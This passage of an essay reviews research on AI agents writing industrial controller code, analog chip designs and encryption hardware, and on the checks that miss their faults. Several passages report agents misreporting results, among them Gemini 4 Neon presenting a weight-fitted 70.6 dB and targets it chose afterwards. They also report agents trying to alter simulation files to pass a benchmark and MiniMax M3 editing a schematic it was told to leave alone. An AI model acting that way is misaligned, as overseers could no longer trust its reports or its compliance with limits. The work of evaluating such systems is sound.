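The Execution Gap is easy to misread. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a smaller gap than GPT-5.5 partly because the check rejected more of its programs, and rejected programs don't count towards the gap. The check is also very weak, so a large gap isn't surprising, but using a proper compiler does not seem to help much. In a related experiment, a commercial compiler accepted programs covering 452 cases, and 179 of those cases (40 per cent) still failed or broke a rule.

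Most failed programs seem to have been stuck rather than slow. Doubling the time limit raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

The models wrote each program in a single turn, without tools or feedback from running it. Few engineers could write a controller for 128 signals that way. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.5. The figures are therefore a better guide to the results of accepting a first draft than to what AI can do when it can test and revise its programs.

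### A program that waited for itself

Kim and colleagues also tried four published systems in which GPT-5.5 checks and repairs its own program. The success rate ranged from 52.9 to 63.0 per cent with these systems and was 61.1 per cent in a comparable run without them. The team had to adapt the systems to its benchmark, so the originals might do better.

One of the failures explains a lot. A gripper starts out holding a workpiece and has to release it onto a receiver. The task description states that a sensor called X22 confirms that the receiver has received the workpiece. GPT-5.5 took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready. Stripped down, its program said:

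```
OpenGripper := Start AND X22;
```

In the simulation, nothing moved for 1,600 scans because the gripper would open only after the workpiece arrived, and the workpiece could not arrive while the gripper was closed.

The system had checked this program with a mathematical tool, using requirements that the model wrote. One was that the gripper must never open unless X22 is on. The tool tried every combination of inputs, allowing X22 to turn on at any moment, and correctly confirmed that the program met this requirement. But the tool had no description of the plant, where X22 could never turn on before the gripper opened. The program passed falsely, as Leveson's reactor program would have, because the code and the check came from the same misreading.

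The description gave the right meaning, so missing knowledge was not the cause. Programs for 11 of the 100 tasks passed all their self-written requirements, and they succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no safety violations. All three failures came from this one program. The 11 tasks may have been among the easier ones, but a pass still seems to be good evidence that a program works, as long as somebody checks what each sensor means before relying on the result.

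### Errors that last for two scans

A test can also miss a fault by looking at the wrong moment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, give the example of a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move along one place on a signal. Machines often use one to follow parts down a conveyor, with a 1 for each faulty part. GPT-4o wrote the equivalent of this:

```
Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
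```

The controller runs these assignments in order, so the new value in `Q0` immediately overwrites all the others. The correct program starts from the far end, with `Q3 := Q2`. In the test, the register held 1111 and a 0 came in. It should have become 0111 but became 0000. On a conveyor, the machine would have lost the record of three faulty parts. Two scans later the test reset the register, so both versions read 0000 and the outputs matched again.

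Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 301 short tasks, most of them taken from code on GitHub and in existing collections. Two PLC engineers reviewed the task descriptions against the original programs. The evaluation software feeds the same inputs to the generated program and the original, and compares every output after every scan. The tests cover 61,424 scans.

Across eight models and four ways of generating the code, 83.99 per cent of programs compiled and 72.07 per cent matched the original throughout. GPT-5.5 got 84.4 per cent right when asked directly. These tasks have a median of two inputs and 29 lines of code, which makes them far smaller than PLCWorld's, and longer programs failed much more often.

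The team then took 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly, and asked how many a less frequent check would have missed:

| Outputs compared | Faulty programs missed |
|---|---|
| Every second scan | 11 (7%) |
| Every fifth scan | 34 (22%) |
| Every tenth scan | 47 (30%) |
| Last scan only | 98 (62%) |

Some of these faults would not matter on a real machine. In one, a light comes on a single scan late, which nobody would notice. The benchmark also treats the original program as correct and requires an exact match. A reviewer attributed only three of the 157 mismatches to numerical precision and the rest to programming errors. Recording every scan is easy in simulation, so there is little reason to sample, but only someone who knows the machine can say which brief errors are harmless.

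Chen and colleagues also let each model write five versions, repair compiler errors, and choose among the versions using its own tests. The success rate rose from 74.6 to 83.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from having five versions to choose from, and the self-written tests added only 1.6 points.

### ABB's ten plants

Large plants such as refineries use distributed control systems, in which dozens of controllers may share the work. A contractor first writes a control narrative, a prose document that can run to 500 pages or more. One rule in it might be that acid may flow into a reactor only while the reactor is between 20 and 90 per cent full. Control engineers then turn the narrative into function block diagrams. For a mid-sized plant, this can take a team of ten more than a year.

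*Spec2Control*, by Koziolek, Braun and colleagues at the automation company ABB (2025), describes a system that uses GPT-5 for this step. The system splits the narrative into sections and picks a standard control strategy for each, such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio. It then chooses blocks from a library, connects them, and sets the alarms. Ordinary software draws the diagram.

Customers' narratives and ABB's block libraries are private, so the team could not publish a test based on them. It had a language model write ten substitute narratives from textbook descriptions and plant diagrams, covering a steel works, a desalination plant and eight other facilities. Experienced engineers checked that the narratives were realistic. The team also made a simpler library of 13 blocks. Engineers reviewed a reference diagram for each of the 65 sections, and the team compared GPT-5's diagrams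 with these references.

GPT-5 chose the right strategy every time. It made 98.6 per cent of the strategy's connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters as specified. In the other five, it left out a value or invented one.

These are very good results, but the 98.6 per cent covers only part of each diagram. The comparison included at most five connections per section, while the diagrams contain up to 68. It left out the "glue logic" of timers and conditions, because there are many valid ways to build it. That glue logic includes much of the logic that stops one device when another has a problem. Nobody tested the diagrams on a simulated plant.

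The reported saving of 94 to 96 per cent of engineers' time also calls for caution, because it leaves out the time spent checking that a diagram is right. The team put this at a median of 43 minutes per section, with or without AI. Adding it to both times reduces the saving to between 63 and 72 per cent. That is still large, but it is based on estimated times, since nobody timed engineers doing the work by hand.

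The team also tried the system on real ABB projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works. For self-contained sections with a single strategy, the output was as good as in the public test. But the documents did not fully explain how to use the libraries, so Koziolek and colleagues had to interview experienced control engineers about how to combine the blocks. Each library also needed its own set of prompts. In Collins's terms, what the engineers knew about combining the blocks was relational tacit knowledge.

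### Running the same plants

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), of the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, turned ABB's 65 sections into Structured Text tasks. They ran each generated program and compared its outputs with those of a hidden reference program, under normal operation and under faults. GPT-5.5 scored 65.4 out of 100, and seven models averaged 52.2. These scores aren't directly comparable with ABB's 98.6 per cent, because the language, the models and the measure all differ. But they suggest that a diagram with the right main connections can still go wrong in many ways when it runs.

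SemaPLC, which was one of the four systems in the PLCWorld experiment, lets a model review its program against a checklist, compile it, and run it with chosen inputs. For one DeepSeek model, the score rose with each addition:

| Checks available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.1 |
| Checklist review | 30.3 |
| Review and compiling | 43.7 |
| Review, compiling and running | 54.1 |

Part of the gain came from programs that now compiled and ran. Running them also exposed wrong behaviour. In a refinery task, a controller had to output 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor was faulty. A draft compiled but output 2,500 in both cases. The agent switched on the low-flow signal, saw the wrong output, and corrected the program.

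In this test, the agent set the inputs itself, and no simulated plant responded. This kind of test would not have caught the gripper that waited for X22, because the tester would have switched X22 on and seen the gripper open. None of the systems in these studies could run its program in a simulation like PLCWorld's, see that the workpiece had not moved, and try again. Letting an agent do this is an obvious next experiment.

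### What the signal list did not contain

A signal list gives the name, address and type of every sensor and actuator, usually with a short description. Kersting and Benndorf (2026) gave an AI assistant such a list for a real machine, along with the machine's existing programs, but report in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* that these were not enough.

The machine is a demonstration plant that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. Light sensors detect the colours, and air-driven cylinders push the chrome and red discs off a conveyor belt into boxes. The researchers had to tell the model where the disc magazines were, that a particular sensor reads TRUE when a magazine is loaded, and that the belt carries discs to the right, past the cylinders in a certain order. They report that agents often write correct code only when they have information about a plant's physical set-up.

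In another case of mismatched salience, nobody had written any of this down, probably because anyone standing next to the machine can see it.

In the published demonstration, a user asks for a particular sequence of discs, the assistant writes the program, and the machine runs it. The assistant has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it, and loading it onto the controller. An engineer has to trigger the compiling and confirm the loading. Kersting and Benndorf have tried it only on this machine and have not yet measured how much the extra information helps.

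Recordings can supply some of what the documents omit, but only for situations that the machine has already been in. *Trace2ST* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Structured Text that reproduces the recorded inputs and outputs of a running controller. On data from an industrial test rig, the recovered control rules closely matched the record (R² of 0.995 and 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit).

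### Testing on the machine

Commissioning, the work of bringing a newly installed machine into service, includes many checks that a simulator skips. The holding sensor in PLCWorld always works and sends its signal to the right input, whereas an electrician in a factory has to connect the sensor to one of perhaps a hundred similar terminals and may choose the wrong one.

Engineers check the wiring first. Control Design's *Step-by-step commissioning for machines with PLCs and HMI* recommends looking at each input with the machine at rest, then changing its state and recording the result. This shows whether a sensor is wired with the wrong polarity. If a gripper's sensor is wired this way, a program that is correct in simulation will read "holding" whenever the gripper is empty.

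Outputs are riskier to test because they make things move. The engineer first disconnects the motor's power, switches on each output from the controller, and confirms that the right relay responds. The engineer then uncouples the motor from the machine, so that it does no damage if it turns backwards, and restores the power to see which way it turns.

Other checks concern the installation. SNC-Lavalin's *Instrumentation Switch Checklist*, a form on the City of Winnipeg's website, includes checks that the sensor is correctly installed and tagged and that someone has tested the air or hydraulic tubing for leaks. A leak is one ordinary reason for an air-driven gripper to close slowly, and a machine running the program with the 150-millisecond timer would then start dropping workpieces.

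Some problems appear only when a person reads the drawing and the program together. Control Design's *Beyond the drawings* gives the example of a start button that is on only while someone presses it, so the program has to remember the press. Both versions of the gripper program above assume that the start signal stays on. With such a button, they would withdraw the command to grip as soon as the operator let go, possibly with the workpiece in the air.

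After these checks, the whole application is tested. ABB's *Commissioning the PLC* requires a functional test before final commissioning and warns that injury or damage could result without one. Safety standards add further requirements. Large systems also go through a factory acceptance test, in which the supplier demonstrates the system before delivery.

AI has so far saved time mainly before machines are commissioned. Midea and KUKA report that it cut development time by an average of 45 per cent in internal projects, on jobs that normally take one person about a month. This figure is self-reported and has no comparison group. One engineer there described an urgent order that arrived the day before a holiday. The team finished the programs that day with the AI agent's help, but still had to go to the customer's site after the holiday to commission the machine.

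An agent connected to the controller could do some of the commissioning too, since it can switch outputs on and read inputs. A person still has to block the sensor by hand, take off the coupling and watch which way the shaft turns. That person could also time the gripper and put the measured range into the specification for the next program.

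## Analog chip design by AI agents

Chip designers have had good circuit simulators for decades, and AI agents now use them to test and revise their own designs. The agents in the PLC studies could not do this with a simulated plant. The results in analog chip design are the strongest evidence so far against the claim that models can't do work that people learn from experienced colleagues.

Analog circuits handle voltages that vary continuously, such as the signal from a microphone, while digital circuits only distinguish between 0 and 1. An analog designer first draws and simulates a schematic, which shows the components, their sizes and their connections. The next step is the layout, which gives the exact shapes of silicon and metal that the factory will make.

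Software runs a design rule check (DRC) to confirm that the shapes in the layout meet the factory's rules, such as the minimum gap between wires. A layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) confirms that the layout contains the same circuit as the schematic. Another program then extracts the resistance and capacitance of the wiring, so the designer can simulate the circuit again with those values included. A layout that passes the checks and still meets its specification in that last simulation has reached "signoff".

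### What layout designers learn from each other

Two wires that run close together act as a small, unintended capacitor. In an analog circuit, this stray capacitance can shift a voltage enough to spoil the result. The factory's layers are also slightly uneven, so two components drawn identically come out slightly different, which engineers call mismatch. Many analog circuits compare signals on two paths, so designers make the paths symmetrical, hoping that any disturbance will affect both equally. They also try to give matching components similar neighbours, as *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* (2025) explains.

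Suppose a circuit needs two pairs of capacitors with the same total capacitance. The four capacitors sit in a row, and an uneven layer makes their values 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. If the designer pairs the first two and the last two, the totals are 2.01 and 2.05. Pairing the outer two and the inner two gives 2.03 for both. This is called a common-centroid arrangement because both pairs have the same centre.

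The trick works here because the values rise steadily. According to *Late Breaking Results* (2025), expert designers combine several layout styles of this kind, but the styles are effective only under linear conditions, which generally do not hold. Circuit designers also traditionally relied on their own expertise to decide by hand which components need to match. *A general approach for identifying hierarchical symmetry constraints for analog circuit layout* (2020) describes several attempts to automate this decision.

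Published papers often leave out details that a designer could get from a colleague. *Analog-DB* (Noori Zadeh and Elamien, 2026) gives the example of an amplifier for wireless sensors whose designers published schematics but no component sizes, bias values or test set-ups. A later designer "can cite that amplifier but cannot rebuild it". Confidentiality agreements with chip factories often forbid publishing such details.

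Engineers had put part of the skill of analog layout into software before language models could help. *ALIGN* (2020), an automatic layout system that follows symmetry rules, produced circuits that performed about as well as those laid out by hand. So at least some of this knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, meaning that people could write it down when they had a reason to.

### An agent with a simulator

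Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, tested whether general-purpose coding agents with no special training in circuits could carry out the whole analog design process, from written specification to signoff. Tape-out is when designers send a finished chip design to the factory.

The main test was an analog-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. This type works like a balance with a set of weights, each half as heavy as the one before. The converter tries the heaviest weight first, keeps or removes it, and moves on to the next. Capacitors serve as the weights, so their ratios must be accurate.

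The converter has 11 bits, which means it can output 2,048 different numbers. Engineers measure its accuracy by comparing the signal with the noise and distortion in the output, in decibels (dB), and can convert the result into an effective number of bits:

effective bits = (dB − 1.76) / 6.02

A perfect 11-bit converter would reach 68 dB. The target after layout was 60 dB, or 9.7 effective bits.

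The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in these runs, writes short programs that generate the schematic and the layout, instead of using a drawing program. It then runs the simulator and the checks, reads the results as text, looks at a picture of the layout, forms a hypothesis about what is wrong, and edits its programs. It repeats this loop tens to hundreds of times, and each round takes between a few minutes and tens of minutes. The design uses SKY130, an openly published process design kit (the files that describe a factory's transistors and layout rules).

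A second language model supervises the work. It gives no design advice, but it sends every agent the same instructions at fixed points. One instruction is to explain any loss of performance after layout "with experiments that change one thing at a time". Another is to identify anything that would pass DRC and LVS but could still make the chip fail. The supervisor repeats the checks itself and recalculates the main results from the raw simulation data. It can also call in a stronger model if the agent gets stuck, which Yoshioka counts as an intervention.

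### The converter with and without a reference design

Yoshioka compared three agents that started with different information. The first received a reference package made from one of Yoshioka's older converters, with its architecture, component proportions, design notes and pictures of the floor plan, but no layout file or confidential factory data. The second received only the specification and a procedure that required it to write and test a simple model of each block before designing it. The third received only the specification.

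| | Reference design | Specification and procedure | Specification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schematic | 66.0 dB | 66.8 dB | 61.2 dB |
| First simulation after layout | 57.7 dB | 53.9 dB | 52.2 dB |
| Final result | 63.7 dB | 62.0 dB | 59.9 dB (failed) |
| Time to first clean layout | 0.9 hours | 11.3 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Total time to signoff | 18.9 hours | 26.8 hours | not reached |
| Area | 0.036 mm² | 0.055 mm² | 0.100 mm² |
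| Help along the way | none | a stronger model | four human hints and a stronger model |

All three schematics met the target, so the reference made little difference at that stage. It helped more in the layout, where the agents without it used 1.6 to 2.8 times as much area. They had to invent a floor plan and left too much room for wiring.

The agent that achieved 62.0 dB reached signoff without a reference design, but it had the procedure and a stronger model's help with repairs. The agent with only the specification missed the target by 0.1 dB under typical conditions and failed badly when the simulation assumed unusually slow or fast transistors.

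Every agent in this comparison also received a layout guideline written by a human designer. It specified a common-centroid arrangement for the capacitors, equal wiring for all of them, and a reference-voltage path with low resistance that is equal on both sides. Junior designers used to learn this kind of rule from senior ones, but the guideline states these rules in two sentences. Because every agent received them, the comparison can't show whether the agents would have followed them unprompted.

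Agents also completed circuits that guideline was not written for. GPT-6.1 Sol took a phase-locked loop, which generates a precise clock signal, from specification to signoff in 52.4 hours. However, the specification prescribed how to estimate the timing noise, because the simulator could not measure it directly. The agent also needed a cap on the area; its first layout was about five times larger than the final one.

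### What the simulator taught the agents

Each converter lost between 8 and 13 dB in its first simulation with realistic wiring. To find out why, the agent with the reference design removed one kind of stray capacitance at a time from the simulation. Almost all the loss came from the wires that lead to the individual capacitors. The agent had spread the few capacitors that make up each smaller weight across the array, so their wires were longer and added more stray capacitance per capacitor. This made the small weights slightly too large. The agent then rearranged the capacitors in rings, with the small weights in the middle, and the result rose from 57.7 to 63.6 dB.

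Yoshioka presents this as a lesson the agent derived from its own experiments. But the agent's guideline already required equal wiring for all the capacitors, and its first layout broke that rule. The agent needed the simulation to work out what the rule meant for this array. A senior designer would have pointed out the long wires to an apprentice.

Something similar happened in the run with only the specification. The threshold of the comparator, the part that decides whether the balance tips left or right, drifted by up to 35 millivolts because the stray capacitances on its two outputs differed by half a femtofarad (5 × 10⁻¹⁶ farads). The agent fixed the drift by rebuilding the comparator symmetrically and, with the stronger model's help, adding a shield and changing some connections.

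Simulating a schematic treats every wire as ideal, so it can miss wiring problems, just as the hypothetical laser simulation would have accepted a capacitor on the bench despite its long leads. Extraction adds the wires' resistance and capacitance to the simulation, which can then reveal the kind of problem that laser builders learned about by visiting a working laboratory.

In *AnalogPortBench*, Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues (2026) measured how much such feedback helps. They asked six models to move ten circuits from an older manufacturing process to SKY130, in 54 tasks, many with a lower supply voltage. The models had no tools. In one condition, a model answered each task three times independently. In the other, it could revise a failed answer up to twice after seeing the simulation results, which listed the measured values and limits but included no hints about the cause of the failure.

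| Tasks solved within three tries | Independent answers | Revision after simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 20% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 26% |

The number of tries was the same, so the gain came from the information. Without feedback, even Opus 5.5 passed at most 22 per cent of the time in any group of harder circuits, though it passed up to 93 per cent of the time on the simplest. Four of the 54 tasks were deliberately impossible. At each setting, 10 or 11 of Opus 5.5's 12 answers to these tasks stated that they were impossible. Only one or two of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers did, and the rest were circuits that missed the limit.

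These results help explain a disagreement in the field. Kochar, Lee and Chandrakasan (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design*, argue that models need expert templates because direct requests for a circuit produce wiring errors. GPT-4o tied a comparator's two inputs together, so it could not compare anything, and newer models left parts unconnected. They took an 8-bit converter as far as the schematic using templates, simulation and a human expert who checked each component of the system. But the failures they show come from models that had to get the circuit right without running it, whereas Yoshioka's agents also made many mistakes but then found many of them.

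### Passes that were false

The agents also reported successes they had not achieved. In the run with the reference design, the first result after layout was 66.99 dB, but the true figure was 57.67 dB. The extraction software had treated the capacitance between signal wires as capacitance to ground, which hid the problem with the capacitor array. An experienced designer would probably have been suspicious of the first result, because the schematic had reached only 65.99 dB and wiring rarely improves a converter.

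Other errors got past the standard checks. One logic block passed LVS although some of its wires were not connected, and one exported layout file had lost its labels.

The strangest false pass came from the stronger model helping the agent that had only the specification. It recalculated the converter's output using weights derived from the extracted capacitances and reported 61.8 dB. A real chip would not have those weights unless somebody calibrated it. The supervising model rejected the claim.

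Yoshioka concludes that someone or something other than the design agent must do the verification. In these runs, another language model did most of the verification, so the checker does not always have to be a person. But that model had the raw data and worked from acceptance criteria that a person had set.

In a further experiment without such a check, Yoshioka asked another agent, Gemini 4 Neon, for a 13-bit converter in two short prompts, with no supervisor, guideline or reference. The second prompt was to do the layout in parallel. The agent divided the work among four subordinate agents, which took 28.6 minutes to produce a layout that passed DRC and LVS.

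The agent set itself a target of 74 dB. Its schematic reached 78.5 dB, but its layout reached only 67.3 dB, even in an optimistic simulation that left out noise and wire resistance. The agent correctly traced the loss to stray capacitance in the capacitor array, the same fault as in the 11-bit converter, but stopped there because nobody had asked it to repair anything. It also reported 70.6 dB, a figure it obtained by adjusting the weights to fit the output, and presented some targets it had chosen afterwards as if it had set them at the start.

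The supervised agents used different models and worked on different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much the supervision alone contributed. The speed still means that drawing the layout now takes far less time than finding out whether it works.

### What the simulations leave out

Nobody has manufactured and measured these converters. The simulations leave out random mismatch between components, interference through the power supply and the silicon, the pads that connect the chip to the outside, and protection against static electricity. The 11-bit simulations also leave out electrical noise. Yoshioka reports one run for each starting condition, so some of the difference in time and area may be due to chance.

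The missing mismatch simulation matters most for tacit skill. Designers use common-centroid arrangements because real capacitors vary across a chip. A simulation without that variation shows no benefit from the arrangement, so an agent that learned only from such simulations would have no reason to adopt it. The agent would have to get the idea from public text or, as here, from a person.

Engineers can simulate random mismatch by varying every component slightly, many times, and counting how often the circuit still works. Long and Zhu (2026), in *AnalogScout*, did this 500 times for the best circuits their agent sized. One amplifier had met every requirement in the agent's own checks, which covered nine combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, but it worked in only 91.4 per cent of the mismatch runs, below the 95 per cent target.

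They also remeasured 156 designs with independent scripts, and 46 failed. Forty failed only because a safety margin was too small under some conditions, and the original checks had tested that margin only under typical ones. The agent's designs failed about as often as a conventional optimiser's (29 of 111, against 3 of 12), so the problem seems to be the checks rather than the use of a language model.

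One part designed by an AI agent has worked in a manufactured chip. In *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent*, Zhang, Li and colleagues condensed the training notes of a design team that had finished more than 50 chips to about 6,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Their agent used the notes to design the ring of connection pads around the edge of a chip. Measurements of the manufactured chip confirmed that it functioned correctly.

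Human designers made the analog core, and the pad ring is the more routine part. New engineers learn the same notes in one to three days. In a test of 30 pad rings, the best versions of the agent passed DRC and LVS on 23. The experiment doesn't measure how much the notes contributed, because no version of the agent lacked only the notes.

### Larger tests of the same skills

The Yoshioka study covers only a few circuits. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) has 50 schematic design tasks by 17 chip designers. Agents had two hours per attempt and could run simulations without limit, and a separate verifier ran hidden tests of the published requirements. Over 2,250 attempts, pass rates ranged from 8.0 per cent for the weakest of 15 configurations to 78.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Of the failed attempts, 98.3 per cent had submitted a valid circuit description, but the circuit did not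 meet all the requirements.

General written advice, such as a handbook, a workflow or a guide to diagnosing faults, changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's six-hour pass rate by at most 3.3 percentage points. A matching reference design, with the right components and connections but no component sizes, raised the rate from 59.3 to 78.0 per cent. The same reference designs raised GPT-5.6 Sol's final rate by only 0.7 points, though they helped it finish sooner.

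A language model wrote those three documents from records of earlier attempts, so this does not show that experts' advice is useless. But the result for references fits Yoshioka's well. Strong models already know suitable schematics, presumably because textbooks contain many of them, and a reference design helps them most where public text is scarce.

Reviewers of the benchmark caught some agents cheating in trial runs, for example by trying to change how the simulated transistors respond to temperature. The organisers then locked the files these agents had tried to change. A pass still doesn't mean a factory could make the circuit, because many tasks set no limit on area and allow ideal components.

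*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tests layout, with 40 tasks and three hours for each attempt. Agents produced a layout file in 91.1 per cent of attempts, but only 21.3 per cent met all the requirements. The average conceals very large differences between models:

| System | Passed DRC | Passed LVS | Passed simulation after layout | Met all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novara | 97.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
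| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| GLM-5.3 (in OpenCode) | 80.0% | 69.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Novara's lead should be treated with some caution, because the company that built this specialised system also built the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra is a general model. Most of its layouts that worked in simulation but failed overall were awkwardly shaped, for example too long and thin to fit beside other circuits. Agents rarely got everything right at once. Of the runs that eventually passed their own layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check, two-thirds needed more than one try.

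*ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered more manufacturing processes, from 180 nanometres down to 3. The best average score was 80.3 out of 100 on tasks from public circuits and 67.0 on private tasks based on chips that had gone through tape-out. The agents' familiarity with the public circuits could explain the gap, but so could the different circuits, processes and software used in the private tasks.

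### Files that cannot leave the building

For most commercial chips, the factory supplies the design kit under a confidentiality agreement, unlike the kit for an open process such as SKY130. An agent that runs on a company's cloud service sends that company the files and results it reads, so a designer who uses one could break the agreement. The best models therefore may not have access to private knowledge that the designer has.

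Yoshioka tried running models on a university's own servers instead, with a commercial 65-nanometre kit. Such models have to be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. There were six tasks, and a separate program checked the results:

- draw an amplifier from a table of sizes
- find the right bias voltage and measure the amplifier's performance
- lay out an inverter
- repair an amplifier layout with four hidden faults
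- design an amplifier from a specification
- repair a voltage regulator with three hidden defects, given only its symptoms

Kimi K3 passed the first five but ran out of time on the regulator. MiniMax M3 passed only the first two. In one run it changed a schematic it had been told to leave alone, and in another it reported measurements that did not match the checker's.

So a local model can already do routine work covered by a confidentiality agreement. But these tasks are much smaller than designing a converter, and Kimi K3 scored only 20 per cent in *AnalogLayoutWorld*, against 71 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that designers still lose a good deal of capability when confidentiality limits them to local models.

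Another way to avoid the problem is to remove the confidential parts of the design. A script produced Yoshioka's reference package by exporting an old design as text and removing everything specific to the factory. Noori Zadeh and Elamien used the same principle to build a public database of 68 circuits, each with its tests and acceptance limits. Component sizes do not transfer well. Of 23 imported sets for voltage regulators, 17 failed their tests at first, but an automatic procedure corrected all 17, usually in one to three rounds of simulation.

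### What designers can hand over

Yoshioka rates adapting a design from a reference as the job best suited to an agent, followed by designing schematics and producing layouts that pass DRC and LVS. Planning a layout from scratch and diagnosing losses after layout are rated only "fair". Agents are worse at verifying their own work, and worst at knowing when to stop, because they keep optimising circuits that already meet the specification.

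An agent that keeps editing a working design can break it. In one attempt in *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol had a passing amplifier after about three hours, kept editing, and submitted a version with too much noise. This happened in only 15 of 990 runs. The agent could not see the verifier's verdict, so a team that saves every version and tests it independently would have gone back to the earlier one.

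Yoshioka advises giving agents exact test conditions, an area limit, a deadline and, where possible, a reference design. The larger worry is that if agents draw the layouts and debug the circuits, junior engineers may never get the practice that teaches them what to be suspicious of.

Yoshioka suggests that senior engineers could solve part of the problem by turning their unwritten standards into automatic checks that run from the start of layout. One such check would calculate the effective weight of every bit in a converter, including the effect of stray capacitance. It would probably have flagged the capacitor arrays in both the 11-bit and 13-bit converters before anyone ran a full simulation.

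## Encryption hardware: what tests and reviews missed

In Yoshioka's main runs, a second language model did most of the checking, and nobody knows how many faults it missed. A team that builds encryption hardware with AI agents has measured how many faults the checks missed in its own project. It introduced hundreds of small faults into a working design, counted how many the tests caught, and ran similar experiments on AI reviewers. Encryption is a favourable case for automatic checking because a published standard specifies exactly what the output should be.

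### Known answers, and a bug they missed

A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption in use today. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. NIST plans to retire the older methods between 2030 and 2035, so makers of secure equipment have a deadline for switching.

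A team from the carmaker Lucid Motors and the Seoul company EYL put both schemes on a plug-in computer card with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running on Anthropic's Claude models wrote the hardware code under a developer's supervision. Agents then moved the design to a newer card with three times the clock speed and stricter requirements for protecting private keys. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes that second project and measures what the project's checks missed.

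Both projects started from a software model of each scheme, which the team calls the oracle. The hardware's output counts as correct only if it matches the oracle's byte for byte. The team built the oracle from public reference programs and its own models, and it reproduced all 285 of NIST's published test cases. The second card passed all 85 cases that its interface could accept. None of NIST's signing cases fitted that interface, so the team prepared 484 more answers on which two independent programs agreed, and the card matched those too.

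These are known-answer tests, which catch only the faults that their inputs trigger. To sign a message, ML-DSA generates a candidate signature, checks the size of its numbers, and starts again if any is too large. On the first card, the memory took two clock cycles to deliver each number, so the check finished before the last one or two arrived.

The mistake mattered only when no other number was out of range. The card passed every known-answer test and about 84,000 further checks before a longer test with random messages produced an invalid signature. The card had accepted its fifth candidate but should have continued to the eighth. Extending the check by one or two steps fixed the bug. Park and colleagues argue that a careful human team relying on the same known-answer tests would have shipped the same bug, which seems right.

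### Breaking the design on purpose

How can a team tell whether its tests would notice a fault? Here is a small invented example. Suppose a signature is valid only if every number in it is below 100, and the circuit checks each number like this:

`accept = (n < 100)`

A test sends a circuit 40, which it should accept, and 150, which it should reject. The test might pass only because it contains a mistake, such as comparing a result with itself. A negative control is a case on which the test must fail. Here, one could connect the test to a circuit that accepts everything. If the test still passes, it isn't checking whether the circuit rejects 150.

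Mutation testing goes further by running the tests on many copies of the design, called mutants, each made with one small fault.

| Mutant | Result for 40 | Result for 150 | Does the test notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n > 100` | rejected | accepted | Yes |
| `n < 101` | accepted | rejected | No |
| `n <= 99` | accepted | rejected | No, but there is no fault to notice |

The second mutant wrongly accepts 100, so the test needs that value as well. The third behaves like the original because no whole number lies between 99 and 100, so no test could catch it. Such harmless mutants make a set of tests look worse than it is.

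In the team's workflow, a test counts only if it passes on the real design, fails on its negative control and fails on every mutant (a version with a deliberately added fault). Agents write the mutants and rework each test until it catches them all. The tests of the host software, which runs on the computer that drives the card, caught all 402 mutants. The rule requires this perfect score, and the score doesn't cover faults the agents didn't think of.

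### What the tests missed

For an independent measure, Park and colleagues used an open-source tool that changes one randomly chosen bit of the circuit. They applied it to three modules, which handle arithmetic, signature verification and decapsulation (the step where the receiver recovers the shared key). The existing tests caught 303 of the 399 faults the tool introduced, or 76 per cent.

A mathematical tool proved that 19 of the other 96 were harmless, because they behaved exactly like the original, and that 22 behaved differently. The result for the remaining 55 was inconclusive. The tests therefore caught between 80 per cent of the real faults (303 out of 380, if all 55 were real) and 93 per cent (303 out of 325, if none were).

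Next, an agent studied the faults that had got through and wrote five new tests, taking the expected results from the specification. This took 1 hour and 43 minutes. The team then tried the old and new tests on a fresh set of 150 faults:

| Faults caught | Arithmetic | Signature verifier | Decapsulation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 399, existing tests | 92% | 67% | 53% | 76% |
| Fresh 150, existing tests | 88% | 76% | 48% | 71% |
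| The same 150, with new tests | 88% | 82% | 74% | 81% |

Most of the improvement in decapsulation came from one rule in the standard. When somebody has tampered with a message, ML-KEM must return a random-looking key instead of an error, so that an attacker learns nothing from the reply. None of the measured tests of that module had sent a tampered message, so a card that broke only this rule would have passed them all. The rule is in a public document that the agents could read, so the gap was not due to a lack of tacit knowledge.

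The rise from 48 to 74 per cent slightly overstates the improvement. Three of the 13 extra catches did not come from wrong outputs, and without them the figure would be 68 per cent. The agent that wrote the tests also had access to the number that determined the fresh set of faults, although its log shows that it generated those faults only after finishing the tests. However, the project's full set of checks would probably have caught more, because the team ran only two or three tests per module and left out the two key-protection modules, whose tests took too long.

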